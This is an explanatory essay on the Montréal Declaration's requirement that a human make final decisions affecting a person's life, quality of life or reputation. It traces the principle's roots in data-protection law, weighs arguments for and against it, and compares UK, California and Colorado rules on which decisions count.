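# Requirements that a human make the final decision when automation affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation

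## What does the principle say, and where does it come from?

Public bodies and companies use software to help make decisions that seriously affect people, such as whether a family receives a benefit, which applicants get an interview, or how soon a patient sees a specialist. The idea that a human should make the final decision in such cases is old in data-protection law and newer in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). One of its plainest statements is a clause in Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a voluntary code of ten ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate AI.

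Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The agency's software compares the income she declared with her employer's records, finds a mismatch and flags the claim as probable fraud. A caseworker may then open the file, ask her about the mismatch, and pay or refuse. Or the agency may let the software refuse every flagged claim while a manager watches the refusal figures, checks a sample of files and changes the settings if too many refusals are wrong. Or the software may refuse her claim, and an official reviews her file afresh only if she objects.

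In this example the claimant is the affected person and the agency is the organisation, meaning the body in whose name the decision is issued. The final decision fixes the outcome for the affected person, and only an appeal or a new decision can change it afterwards. When the caseworker decides, a human makes the final decision. When the manager watches the figures, the software's refusal is the final decision and the manager exercises human oversight, which means that people supervise a system or decision process at any stage, whether or not they decide each case. The official who answers the objection carries out human review, which means that a person reconsiders a decision after it has taken effect, usually because the affected person asked. The claimant may already have missed a rent payment by then.

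Meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer who considers the case and has the competence and authority to change the outcome. The reviewer is the person who is supposed to consider a system's output and decide the case, such as a caseworker. A reviewer with forty flagged files a day may confirm each flag within seconds, perhaps partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If no human takes a meaningful part in a decision before it takes effect, the decision is solely automated, even if an official's name is on the letter.

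The stakes in the example are realistic. Raso's *Responsible AI* (2024), a legal scholar's critical study of the Montréal Declaration, describes how digital government projects can wrongly deny people benefits, make them do extensive paperwork to prove their case and leave them in debt. These harms fall mostly on people who are already marginalized or who don't fit what the system treats as normal.

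### The clause, phrase by phrase

The requirement is the second clause of Principle 9, on responsibility. In every area where someone must make a decision that "affects a person's life, quality of life, or reputation", a human being must take "the final decision", "where time and circumstance permit", and that decision "should be free and informed".

The clause's scope depends on the effect of the decision, whatever the sector or technology, so it covers a private landlord's tenant screening as well as a court's ruling on parole. The clause does not mention AI. Only the heading of Principle 9, which concerns the development and use of AI systems, links it to AI. The glossary that Université de Montréal appended to the text has no entry for "quality of life", "reputation" or "final decision", so readers have to work out what these terms cover.

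The words on time and circumstance create an exception. Time is easier to interpret, since a system that must block a suspicious card payment within a fraction of a second cannot wait for a clerk. "Circumstance" is much looser. An agency with two million claims and three hundred caseworkers could argue that its circumstances never permit a human to decide each claim, and the wording does not rule this out. The next clause, on the decision to kill, contains no exception.

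The phrase "final decision" separates the clause from weaker requirements. Neither the manager nor the official in the benefit example would satisfy it, since the refusal takes effect before either of them considers the claim. Software may still gather the records, score the claim and recommend a refusal, provided that a person then decides. Raso argues in her study that software, databases, officials and institutions produce an agency's decisions together, and that it is misleading to picture any one of them as the decision-maker. If she is right, a rule about who acts last leaves out much that shapes the result, such as the choice of records to compare and the point at which a mismatch counts as fraud.

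The Declaration's principles are also in tension with each other. Principle 9 gives people the decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation, but Principle 5, on democratic participation, sets rules for AI systems that make such decisions. The systems' creators must be able to understand how they work, and the people who use them or live with the consequences should be able to get a justification in language they understand. Anyone using a service should also know if an AI system made a decision about them. The drafters evidently expected AI systems to keep making these decisions. Principle 5 may cover the cases in which time and circumstance do not permit a human decision, or the drafters may have used "decision" loosely, for recommendations as well as final acts. Université de Montréal asks readers to interpret the principles coherently and ranks none above another,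 which is compatible with either reading.

"Free and informed" describes the human decision-maker's decision, but it is the phrase most open to misunderstanding because it sounds like a reference to the affected person's consent. In the benefit example, the caseworker's decision has to be free and informed, and the claimant's agreement to automated processing would not make up for a caseworker who merely confirms the flag. The Declaration deals with the affected person's consent in Principle 3, on privacy, which prohibits AI systems from building profiles of people's preferences in order to influence them without their "free and informed consent".

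The French text confirms this reading. *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (Université de Montréal, 2018) has "cette décision devrait être libre et éclairée", and the adjectives agree with "décision". The phrase comes from the law of consent, especially medical consent. Article 10 of Québec's Civil Code forbids interference with a person's body without consent that is "libre et éclairé", except where the law provides otherwise, and France's public health code uses the same two words for consent to medical treatment. Article 1399 of the Québec code applies them to contracts too, and lists error, fear and lesion (roughly, the exploitation of one party by the other) as things that can spoil consent. Applied to a reviewer, the phrase suggests a decision not spoiled by pressure or ignorance. I infer this from the vocabulary, since the Declaration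 does not spell out the standard.

The two language versions differ in other ways:

| | English text | French text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A human being "must" take the final decision | The final decision "devrait revenir" (should fall) to a human being |
| Exception | Where time and circumstance permit | None |
| Quality of the decision | "Should" be free and informed | "Devrait" (should) be free and informed |

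The English text therefore sets a firm duty with an exception, while the French sets a softer duty without one. The difference may be small in practice, since "should" allows some departures. But an organisation that wants to know whether urgency excuses it will find an answer only in the English text.

### How the Declaration was made

Université de Montréal launched the project on 3 November 2017. Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI proposed seven starting values, including responsibility, and the organisers then put these to the public. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, groups of five to eight people met with a facilitator, discussed scenarios set in 2025 and suggested rules to deal with the problems they found. One scenario concerned Soline, an elderly woman with dementia who lives at home with a care robot, and the group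 asked whether her family and medical staff would still be responsible for her. More than 500 people took part in about fifteen such workshops. According to openparliament.ca, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, later gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a broader count of over 20 public events in eight months, mainly in Québec but also in Paris and Brussels.

The full report on these discussions, Université de Montréal's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), records that most participants wanted AI to remain a tool and a human being to make the final decision, whether the matter was a court ruling, a hiring decision or a diagnosis. "AI proposes, mankind disposes," one of them said. A table that discussed preventive arrest wrote that the final decision "must always require human intervention". Of the 45 discussion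 tables, 29 chose responsibility as a priority, more than chose any other value. The organisers called the question of whether humans or AI should have the last word "decision sovereignty", and they treated the affected person's free and informed consent as a separate topic.

*Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the French account of the method, reports the majority view that the final decision must stay with a human when fundamental interests are at stake. That limit is close to the scope that the clause ended up with. Neither summary of the workshops' main results mentions an exception for urgency, so the drafters probably added the words on time and circumstance. The workshops were not a survey of public opinion, since the participants were not a random sample and worked from a list of values on which experts had already placed responsibility. But they do show that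 people who spent hours on concrete scenarios, in both health care and criminal justice, repeatedly demanded that a human make the final decision.

By the end, the seven values had become ten principles. The university and its partner, the public research funder Fonds de recherche du Québec, presented them on 4 December 2018, according to *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an announcement from Québec's AI research institute, Mila.

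Individuals and organisations can sign the Declaration, but signing creates no legal duty. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Dilhac called it non-binding and hoped that its principles would be adopted in industrial standards and legislation. He compared it to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for research on human subjects. The comparison is a little generous. Helsinki has practical force largely because ethics committees and medical journals check research against it, but no comparable body checks AI systems before they are used on benefit claimants.

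There is little evidence on what signatories do with the text. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023) contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and obtained about ten interviews. The answers on responsibility varied widely. One organisation thought users should see the model's reasoning so that they could reach their own solutions, which is close to an informed human decision. Another had its engineers hand responsibility to an ethicist who followed the project from design to market. The study cannot show how many signatories keep the final decision with a person, because the interviews were few and confidential, and the organisations that agreed to talk were probably among the more committed.

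### Older rules in data-protection law

The idea is forty years older than the Declaration. France passed a data-processing law on 6 January 1978, after a public outcry over a government plan to link administrative files on citizens. The law's second article barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person or their personality. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for their decision. The third article gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

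The European version grew out of the European Commission's fear that diverging national privacy laws would hinder the internal market, as Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019). The Commission proposed a directive in 1990, and the final text followed in 1995 after negotiation. Article 15 of this Data Protection Directive required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied when a decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Exceptions covered some contracts, as well as decisions that a law authorised with safeguards.

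Regulators and courts made little use of Article 15, partly because the word "solely" let an organisation argue that the rule did not apply if any employee had handled the file. Weak enforcement of the Directive as a whole also contributed. Hoofnagle and colleagues note that large data companies faced fines smaller than an entry-level engineer's yearly pay. They cite the French regulator, which in 2017 fined Facebook its maximum of 150,000 euros for tracking users.

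The Montréal clause reaches further than Article 15. It applies whether or not the software evaluates anyone's personality, it has no exception for contracts, and it sets a standard for the human decision, whereas the Directive addressed only decisions made without a human. But Article 15, though neglected, was binding law, and the European Union carried its rule over into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018.

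## Why should a person make the final decision?

The drafters of these early rules left little record of why a person should decide. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found almost no trace of the concerns that led to Article 15. One scholar had attributed the article to the risk that automation would reduce people's role in important decisions. Huq dismissed this explanation as circular and rejected every other justification he considered.

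Other scholars think there are good reasons for a person to make the final decision, and Shany (2023) has examined those offered for recognising this as a new human right. The four most important arguments appeal to dignity, individual justice, role-reversibility and answerability. None of them depends on people making fewer mistakes than machines overall.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity is that a person should make serious decisions about someone because the organisation responsible owes her recognition as a particular person with a life and reasons of her own. The argument depends on the premise that another person can give this recognition but software cannot, since software only processes data points about her.

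Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, lists the reduction of individuals to data points among the dangers of automated decisions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, reported three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions, in which participants raised related concerns, including arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that law has traditionally earned its credibility by examining the individual closely, whereas a predictive algorithm takes its authority from patterns in a population.

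Huq traces the dignity argument for human decisions to Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state, in some circumstances, to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that this would violate dignity by treating people as objects. But under that law a government minister would have given the order, so the case shows that human decisions can violate dignity too.

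Huq takes this point much further. He notes that a survey of US Supreme Court opinions found the justices using "dignity" in five different senses, and he doubts that a human decision respects people more in any of them. In a busy welfare office, a claimant must expose her failings to a powerful stranger who may rank her in minutes and may dislike her. An impersonal system might spare her this experience. He also suggests that wanting a human to decide is a habit our children may not share.

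Part of Huq's evidence is that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. That is weak support, because those users chose to talk to a chatbot and it had no power to refuse them anything. A claimant whose rent is at stake may accept some embarrassment to know that a person read her letter. Still, people differ about this. In the experiments by Binns and colleagues, thinking about the fact that a decision was automated eased some concerns about justice and raised others.

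### Individual justice

Suppose a housing association uses software to score applicants for a tenancy. Everyone starts with 100 points and loses 10 for each rent payment missed in the past two years and 5 for each change of address. The software refuses anyone below 60. Amina and Beth have each missed three payments and moved three times, so each scores 100 − 30 − 15 = 55, and the software refuses both.

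Software that screens rental applicants gives Beth and Amina the same output because their inputs are identical. Beth overspent, but Amina's husband controlled her bank account and kept the rent money, and after she left him she moved between refuges. Amina's record is accurate, but it is a poor guide to whether she will pay now that she controls her own income. A reviewer who reads her letter can see this and offer her the tenancy.

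The association could add a field for domestic abuse, but the next applicant may have missed payments because a bank froze his account by mistake. No list of fields will cover everything that can happen to people. Each new field also just creates a smaller group whose members the software again treats alike, so the assessment is still not individual.

The general argument is as follows:

1. Justice sometimes requires a decision to respond to facts that no rule foresaw.
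2. Software applies a rule, or a pattern learned from earlier cases, to inputs that its designers chose in advance.
3. A person can notice a fact outside those inputs, see why it matters and depart from the rule.
4. So a person should make the decision.

Aristotle thought that for some matters, no general statement can be right. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgment can serve it.

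Some evidence suggests that human decision-makers use facts of this kind. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail rulings by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, the researchers built the whole set of simple decision trees that fitted the rulings about as well as the best tree did, and identified the rulings that none of those trees predicted. These made up between 2 and 33 per cent of a magistrate's cases. When the researchers read a sample of the files, they traced every unexplained ruling in the sample to an error in the data, to charges in other counties that the data left out, or to details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the database had no place for. Only the last group is individual justice in Binns's sense, and better records would deal with the rest.

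The second premise is weaker than it was when most systems read only fixed fields. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses Nevada's plan for a tool that reads hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment-benefit cases and recommends a ruling. A tool like that could read Amina's letter and may well be able to spot the case for an exception, so the argument has to rest on who should have the authority to make one.

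Huq objects that the law often leaves no room for exceptions. If a statute fixes an income limit, an applicant's story is as irrelevant as a driver's reason for exceeding a 50-mile-per-hour speed limit. The objection holds for rules like these, which a reviewer cannot lawfully ignore. It is weaker where the test is whether someone is vulnerable or made reasonable efforts, although Huq expects many of those tests to become fixed rules through routine use.

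Discretion also makes decisions less consistent. Beth may ask why Amina got a flat on the same record, and there is a good answer. But another reviewer might have refused Amina, so the result would depend on who opened the file. Binns argues that any system that includes a person faces this tension with consistency and fairness. He adds that organisations may apply human judgment unevenly, so that some people get individual justice and others get only the score.

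### Role-reversibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people in a democracy may judge one another because those who judge are also open to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft, for example, could one day stand trial before a jury herself. On this view, each verdict is an act of self-rule, and the thought that the roles might be reversed gives the judge a reason for humility. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its home, so it lacks this source of authority however accurate its verdict. They therefore argue that a person must judge until machines can themselves be defendants.

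Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a state with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. If its purpose is to restrain cruelty, for example, a legislature could cap the penalties an AI system may impose and publish all the system's rulings. Role-reversibility would then be essential only while humans do the judging.

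Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Huq considers mercy a poor basis for a right because a judge grants it at her discretion and nobody is entitled to it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a state that abolished the power to pardon would take something from every prisoner, even though no prisoner has a right to a pardon.

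The more serious difficulty is scope, because the Montréal clause covers juries, judges, banks and private landlords alike. The argument fits juries very well, since courts draw them from the public. It fits a salaried judge who will never need housing benefit rather less well, and it hardly fits a bank or a private landlord, since neither governs in the name of its customers.

### Answerability and the moral crumple zone

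One argument for having a person make the final decision is that someone harmed by a decision can reasonably ask for the reasons and blame somebody if they are bad. Software can produce an explanation, but it cannot deserve blame or make amends. The Montréal Declaration likewise states, in the clause just before the one on final decisions, that only human beings can bear responsibility for decisions stemming from an AI system's recommendations.

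The conclusion does not follow as it stands. An organisation can answer for decisions that none of its employees made, just as a food company answers for a contaminated tin that none of its employees inspected. Levitina notes that the General Data Protection Regulation already makes the organisation in control of the data responsible for its automated decisions. The reasons for a decision do not have to come from the person who made it either. Under Principle 5 of the Declaration, the justification for an AI system's decision should take the same form as the one we would demand of a human, so the drafters evidently thought such a justification was possible.

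Huq argues that human reasons may be about as opaque as a model's. Courts often rule on evidence without explaining why, and a defendant with little education may find a criminal trial as baffling as an algorithm. He also thinks a machine's decision has reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose the goal, the training data and the features.

The remaining part of the argument is that an official who must sign a particular refusal and defend it to the claimant has a reason to examine the file carefully first. A company's general liability doesn't give anyone in the office quite the same reason. But this works only if the official can act on what she finds.

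A person who makes the final decision may be blamed for an outcome she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused on the operators' errors.

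In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers who require a human in the process often fail to specify that person's role. The role matters because someone who is there to catch errors needs time, training and the power to intervene, while someone who is there to take the blame does not.

Nevada's plan, as AUSPUBLAW describes it, shows how a reviewer can end up in that position. The tool would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the recommendation signs it. One who disagrees must revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. An investigation could help the agency find faults in the tool, but it also makes disagreeing more burdensome than agreeing. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data-protection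 authority, explains that people who decide under severe time pressure stay close to an algorithm's suggestion. They may also find it harder to depart from the system if their organisation treats the algorithm as responsible for the decision.

The Declaration makes this problem harder. Under the last clause of Principle 9, it is not reasonable to blame the people involved in developing or using an AI system for harm it causes if the system is proven reliable and was used as intended. A benefit agency's fraud model might be right about 98 of every 100 claims it flags, and a caseworker might confirm one of the two wrong flags, so that a family loses its benefit. The developers could plead that the model is reliable. If the caseworker counts as a user, she is excused too, and nobody is to blame for the family's loss. If she doesn't count as a user because the final decision was hers, she alone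 is to blame.

There are two ways to resolve this dilemma. The first is to read the clause narrowly, as covering only harm inflicted by an AI system. A refusal that a caseworker signs is arguably the agency's act, so the managers who set her quota cannot use the model's reliability as an excuse. The second is to separate blame from responsibility. An agency can owe the family an explanation, back payments and compensation even if no individual did anything blameworthy. The Declaration doesn't define either term, but this reading makes the two clauses compatible and places the duty on the body with the power to remedy the harm.

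The moral crumple zone is therefore an objection to using powerless reviewers, which the requirement of a free and informed decision already rules out. The objection does defeat any version of the requirement that a human signature alone would satisfy.

### The case for a better machine

Huq's proposal covers state decisions that grant benefits or impose coercion in large numbers, where there is enough past data for useful predictions. His examples include welfare, bail and sentencing, but not most trials. Because people already shape every such system by designing it, a right to a human decision adds something only if it requires a person to step in after the machine has classified someone.

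Huq's main objection is that this extra step may do harm. He argues that the law protects the accuracy of the process as a whole and doesn't promise anyone a correct result. The standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, for instance, allows for some wrongful convictions. For tasks that both can do, Huq interprets the evidence as showing that machines usually make fewer errors than people, and that people who correct machines often add new errors. As a comparison, he cites the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple non-machine algorithm that the US Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq admits that disparity alone doesn't prove that a system is flawed.

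Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases heard by magistrates in Harris County. They found that the same magistrate reached similar outcomes 76 per cent of the time, while different magistrates reached the same ruling only about 55 per cent of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. For many defendants, the outcome evidently depended on which magistrate was on duty.

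Huq also considers the most sympathetic case for human intervention. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she got it back only after one conscientious official investigated. Huq replies that a right of appeal would also attract people whom the system had correctly refused, and that officials cannot easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. He adds that wealth and education would influence who appealed. If the data are bad, he would rather spend money on correcting them for everyone than on appeals.

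Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human decision. Statisticians call a risk score calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it rates at 20 per cent risk go on to do the thing predicted. Huq uses the term more broadly. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. He concedes that scholars still have to work out what those last conditions involve. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

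The two sides disagree about what the organisation owes Catherine Taylor. For Huq, what matters is whether a flawed system classified her, and an error by a good system does not by itself wrong her. On the other view, she has a claim about her own case, however well the system does with other people. The two sides could agree on every error rate and still disagree about this, so better statistics cannot settle it. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) makes a related point against arguments from human error, that simply comparing flawed humans with machines overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

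Huq himself concedes that machines should not make decisions that have an ethical component, or decisions that lack a sound measure of what the system should predict, such as a teacher's quality. The decision to excuse Amina's arrears is surely ethical, as is a decision to show mercy. Even the Texas researchers, who found human judgment erratic, hold that people must always be available to correct wrong data and deal with extenuating circumstances.

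### Every case, or only on appeal?

Of the four arguments, only role-reversibility clearly supports requiring a human in every case it covers. It concerns the authority of the judgment, so even a correct ruling that nobody contests needs a human judge. But it applies only to the use of public power, and it is most persuasive for criminal trials.

If dignity requires an organisation to recognise everyone as a person, whatever they want, then a human must make the final decision even for people who would prefer a machine. If this duty exists for the affected person's sake, she should be able to choose a machine instead. The second version is easier to defend because people's reactions vary so much.

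Individual justice mostly supports an appeal, because only some cases contain a fact that the system missed, and the affected person usually knows what it is. Amina can explain her arrears after the refusal, while Beth has nothing to add. But an appeal is enough only if Amina learns why she was refused, is able to write the letter and can still get the flat when a reviewer reads it. If the association would have let the flat to someone else by then, a person has to review her application before it is refused. Huq's point about wealth and education is also a reason to ask every applicant about unusual circumstances before the software decides.

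Answerability requires an organisation to give reasons and an official to have the power to reverse the decision. An appeal can provide both. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to appeal, modelled on due process, in addition to general regulation of the systems. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the existing European right to a human decision has failed at every purpose it examines, from accuracy to dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to involve people within the "loop" (the process that produces each decision) and also before, after and above it.

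The Montréal clause requires more than a right to appeal, and it applies to landlords and banks as well as courts. The best arguments for holding private organisations to it are that they have a duty to respect everyone's dignity, and that an appeal would sometimes come too late to undo the harm a decision causes.

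## Which decisions affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation?

Taken literally, the Montréal clause covers almost any decision about a person, even a film recommendation, since a dull film slightly reduces someone's quality of life. The clause surely wasn't meant to cover film recommendations, but it sets no minimum level of harm and defines none of its three categories. "Life" could mean survival, as when a hospital decides who gets an intensive-care bed, or the course of someone's life, which would include parole. "Quality of life" presumably covers income, housing, health and work. Reputation is what other people think of someone, and a decision can damage it without affecting the person's rights, money or health, at least at first.

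Lawmakers who regulate automated decisions must all decide which ones matter enough to be covered. European lawmakers have described how serious the effect must be, while those in California and Colorado have listed the sectors in which decisions count.

### Legal or similarly significant effects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a decision that "produces legal effects" for someone or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation defines neither phrase. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the European Union but has since rewritten this part. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and make it easier for organisations to automate decisions. The threshold hardly changed, as a decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a "similarly significant effect".

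The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, explains this threshold in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), published for consultation on 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a legal effect as a change to someone's legal status or rights, such as a refused visa, a tax bill or a fine. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. The ICO tells organisations that are unsure to consider how far a decision affects a person's finances, employment, health, education, housing or access to essential services. It also names reputation, giving the example of automated scores that influence trust ratings or professional standing. These factors cover nearly everything that "quality of life" could reasonably mean.

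The ICO judges whether an automated decision is significant by its effect on the person. In one of its examples, a bank's system freezes an account over suspected fraud. This can be a significant decision, because the customer loses access to her money and may face other problems as a result. In another, a video service chooses what to recommend, which typically isn't significant even though it relies entirely on profiling and no human takes part. The ICO doesn't exempt recommendations in general, however. It considers that a game that profiles children to keep them playing probably has a significant effect, and it gives a similar warning about recommendations that nudge susceptible teenagers towards unhealthy eating.

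The same kind of decision can also be significant for some people only. A two-day account freeze may merely annoy a customer with savings and a second account, but it could stop another from paying her rent if her wages arrive in the frozen account the day before it is due. The ICO advises organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can tell the two groups apart. A bank rarely can, since it doesn't see its customers' accounts elsewhere or know whether a relative would lend them the rent. Finding out would mean collecting more personal data, which seems at odds with the purpose of data-protection law. In practice, then, the effect on the people a decision would hurt most sets the standard for everyone. This is a sensible way to read the Montréal clause too, although it increases the number of cases that need a human.

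The ICO's approach has a gap when an organisation uses a simple rule. The ICO considers that a system rejecting a type of payment card the business doesn't accept makes no decision of its own, because a person made that choice in advance. That seems right for payment cards, but a landlord who automatically rejects everyone below a fixed income could make the same argument, even though the applicant still loses the flat. The Montréal clause depends on the effect on the person, so it leaves less room for this argument.

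### Lists of sectors

California's rules, issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), apply to businesses but not to courts or benefit offices. They define a "significant decision" as one that results in the "provision or denial" of financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare (quoted in Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*). Employment decisions include promotion, pay and dismissal as well as hiring. The housing category doesn't cover a booking system that turns someone away only because the building is full.

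An earlier draft also covered insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services, and it applied to decisions about "access to" a service as well as its provision or denial. Francis and Gluck point out that the "access to" wording might have caught a navigation app that directs someone to a hospital. That is a good reason to drop the phrase, but it doesn't explain why the agency removed insurance. In the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency said it had removed these items to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time" and might revisit the definition. It did not argue that being refused insurance matters less than being refused a loan.

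The change followed a dispute over the rules as a whole. CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, had argued that the draft exceeded the agency's legal powers and would hurt consumers. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog accused the agency of giving in to large companies.

Colorado's list is longer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a "consequential decision" as one that relates to education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial services, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services and public benefits. A decision to charge someone a worse price in one of these areas also counts if the price is likely to materially limit their access. The state's 2024 AI act, which this statute replaced, also covered legal services. Colorado's rules apply even where a person makes the decision, if software had more than a trivial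 influence on the outcome, whereas California's apply only where software replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making.

Both sets of rules start on 1 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), although a federal court order limits Colorado's power to enforce its statute for now.

### Five cases

The table applies the three tests to five decisions that arguably fall under the Montréal clause. The UK column follows the ICO's draft.

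| Decision | UK: significant effect? | California: significant decision? | Colorado: consequential decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's software refuses a loan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A marketplace lowers a seller's rating | Depends on the seller | Probably not | Probably not |
| A company shares a false fraud flag with other firms | Probably | Not the flag itself, though a bank's later refusal of an account may be | Probably not, because of the exclusion for fraud prevention |
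| Software scores a prisoner for parole | The ruling on release would, under separate criminal-justice rules with a similar threshold | No | Probably not |
| A platform removes a social-media account | Depends on the user | Usually not | No, because of the exclusion for content moderation |

The loan clearly qualifies under every test. A prisoner waiting for parole has more at stake than anyone else in the table, yet both state definitions leave him out. Other laws govern parole, so he has some protection. But a list of sectors evidently can't be used to rank what matters most to people, because it reflects which organisations a particular statute binds and which sectors its drafters kept.

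A potter who earns most of her income through an online marketplace may lose almost all her orders if her rating drops and her bowls fall to the fourth page of the search results. Nobody has refused her anything, so it is hard to identify a "provision or denial" under California's definition. Colorado's employment category requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, and she isn't the marketplace's employee. The ICO's draft allows for her case because the assessment depends on how the rating affects her income and professional standing. The same drop might hardly affect a retired man who sells a few old books a year.

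How much it matters to lose the account also depends on the person. For a wedding photographer who finds her clients there, removal is closer to being fired than to getting a bad film recommendation. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts an account or its content for breaking the law or the service's terms to give the user reasons, whether a person or software imposed the restriction. This duty doesn't depend on how much the account matters to the user, so it is simpler to apply than the significant-effect threshold. But it requires an explanation, not the human decision that the Montréal clause would require.

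Neither a list of sectors nor an effect threshold is enough alone. A list is easier to follow, since an organisation knows whether it is a lender, for example. An effect threshold leaves an organisation to judge the impact of its own decisions, and it has an incentive to judge that impact small. A workable reading of the clause would always cover the listed sectors and test all other decisions by their effect.

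### Reputation

Reputation is the least regulated of the clause's three categories. No US list in the table includes it, and in the UK it appears in the regulator's draft guidance but not in the statutory definition. Human-rights law protects reputation in general terms. Rules on decisions have difficulty protecting it because an automated label can do harm before anyone makes a formal decision.

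Suppose a parcel company's software flags Daniel as a likely fraudster after he reports two missing parcels, which a neighbour had stolen. The company shares the flag with forty online shops. One shop stops letting him pay in instalments, another cancels his order, and a third puts each of his purchases through a slow manual check. Each of these decisions is minor, and each shop can truthfully say it relied on someone else's information. The serious harm occurs when the company shares the flag. Deleting it later may not help much if the shops have kept copies.

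Under California's rules, reputational harm matters mainly when a business assesses the risks of using personal information. The rules list it among eight examples of harm to consider, and the CPPA illustrates it with the stigma someone could suffer if a dating app revealed their sexual preferences to outsiders. Francis and Gluck note that the business doesn't have to record these harms in the report that regulators can demand, so an outsider would struggle to check whether the business took them seriously.

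Colorado gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data used in a decision, but the right doesn't extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If a record wrongly stated that a lender had lost money to an applicant's fraud, she could have it corrected. If it gave her a fraud risk of 91 out of 100, she could correct the facts behind the score but couldn't insist on a different score. The score may be the greater threat to her reputation, because another firm can check a specific accusation but can do very little with a bare number except believe it.

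The ICO's draft deals with this better because it defines a decision broadly. A conclusion that someone reaches by analysis can count if it may influence what happens next. Under that definition, the parcel company's mark could be a decision even before a shop acts on it. The EU's highest court similarly held in its SCHUFA judgment that an automatically generated credit score can itself count as a decision.

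With labels like these, disclosure to other people usually determines the outcome, so a human decision does the most good at that point. The parcel company could let its software hold Daniel's refund for a day, which would protect the company and inconvenience him only slightly. A reviewer would then look at the evidence before the company sent the mark to the shops. This would also take far fewer reviewers than requiring a person to approve every internal alert.

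Most of a rating is arithmetic, which software can do without a human, but a person should make some of the decisions that affect it. Suppose the potter has 40 five-star reviews and 10 two-star reviews, an average of 4.4. The marketplace's software then deletes 30 of the five-star reviews as suspected fakes, and her average falls to 3.5. The deletion amounts to an accusation that she cheated, so a person should decide whether she did.

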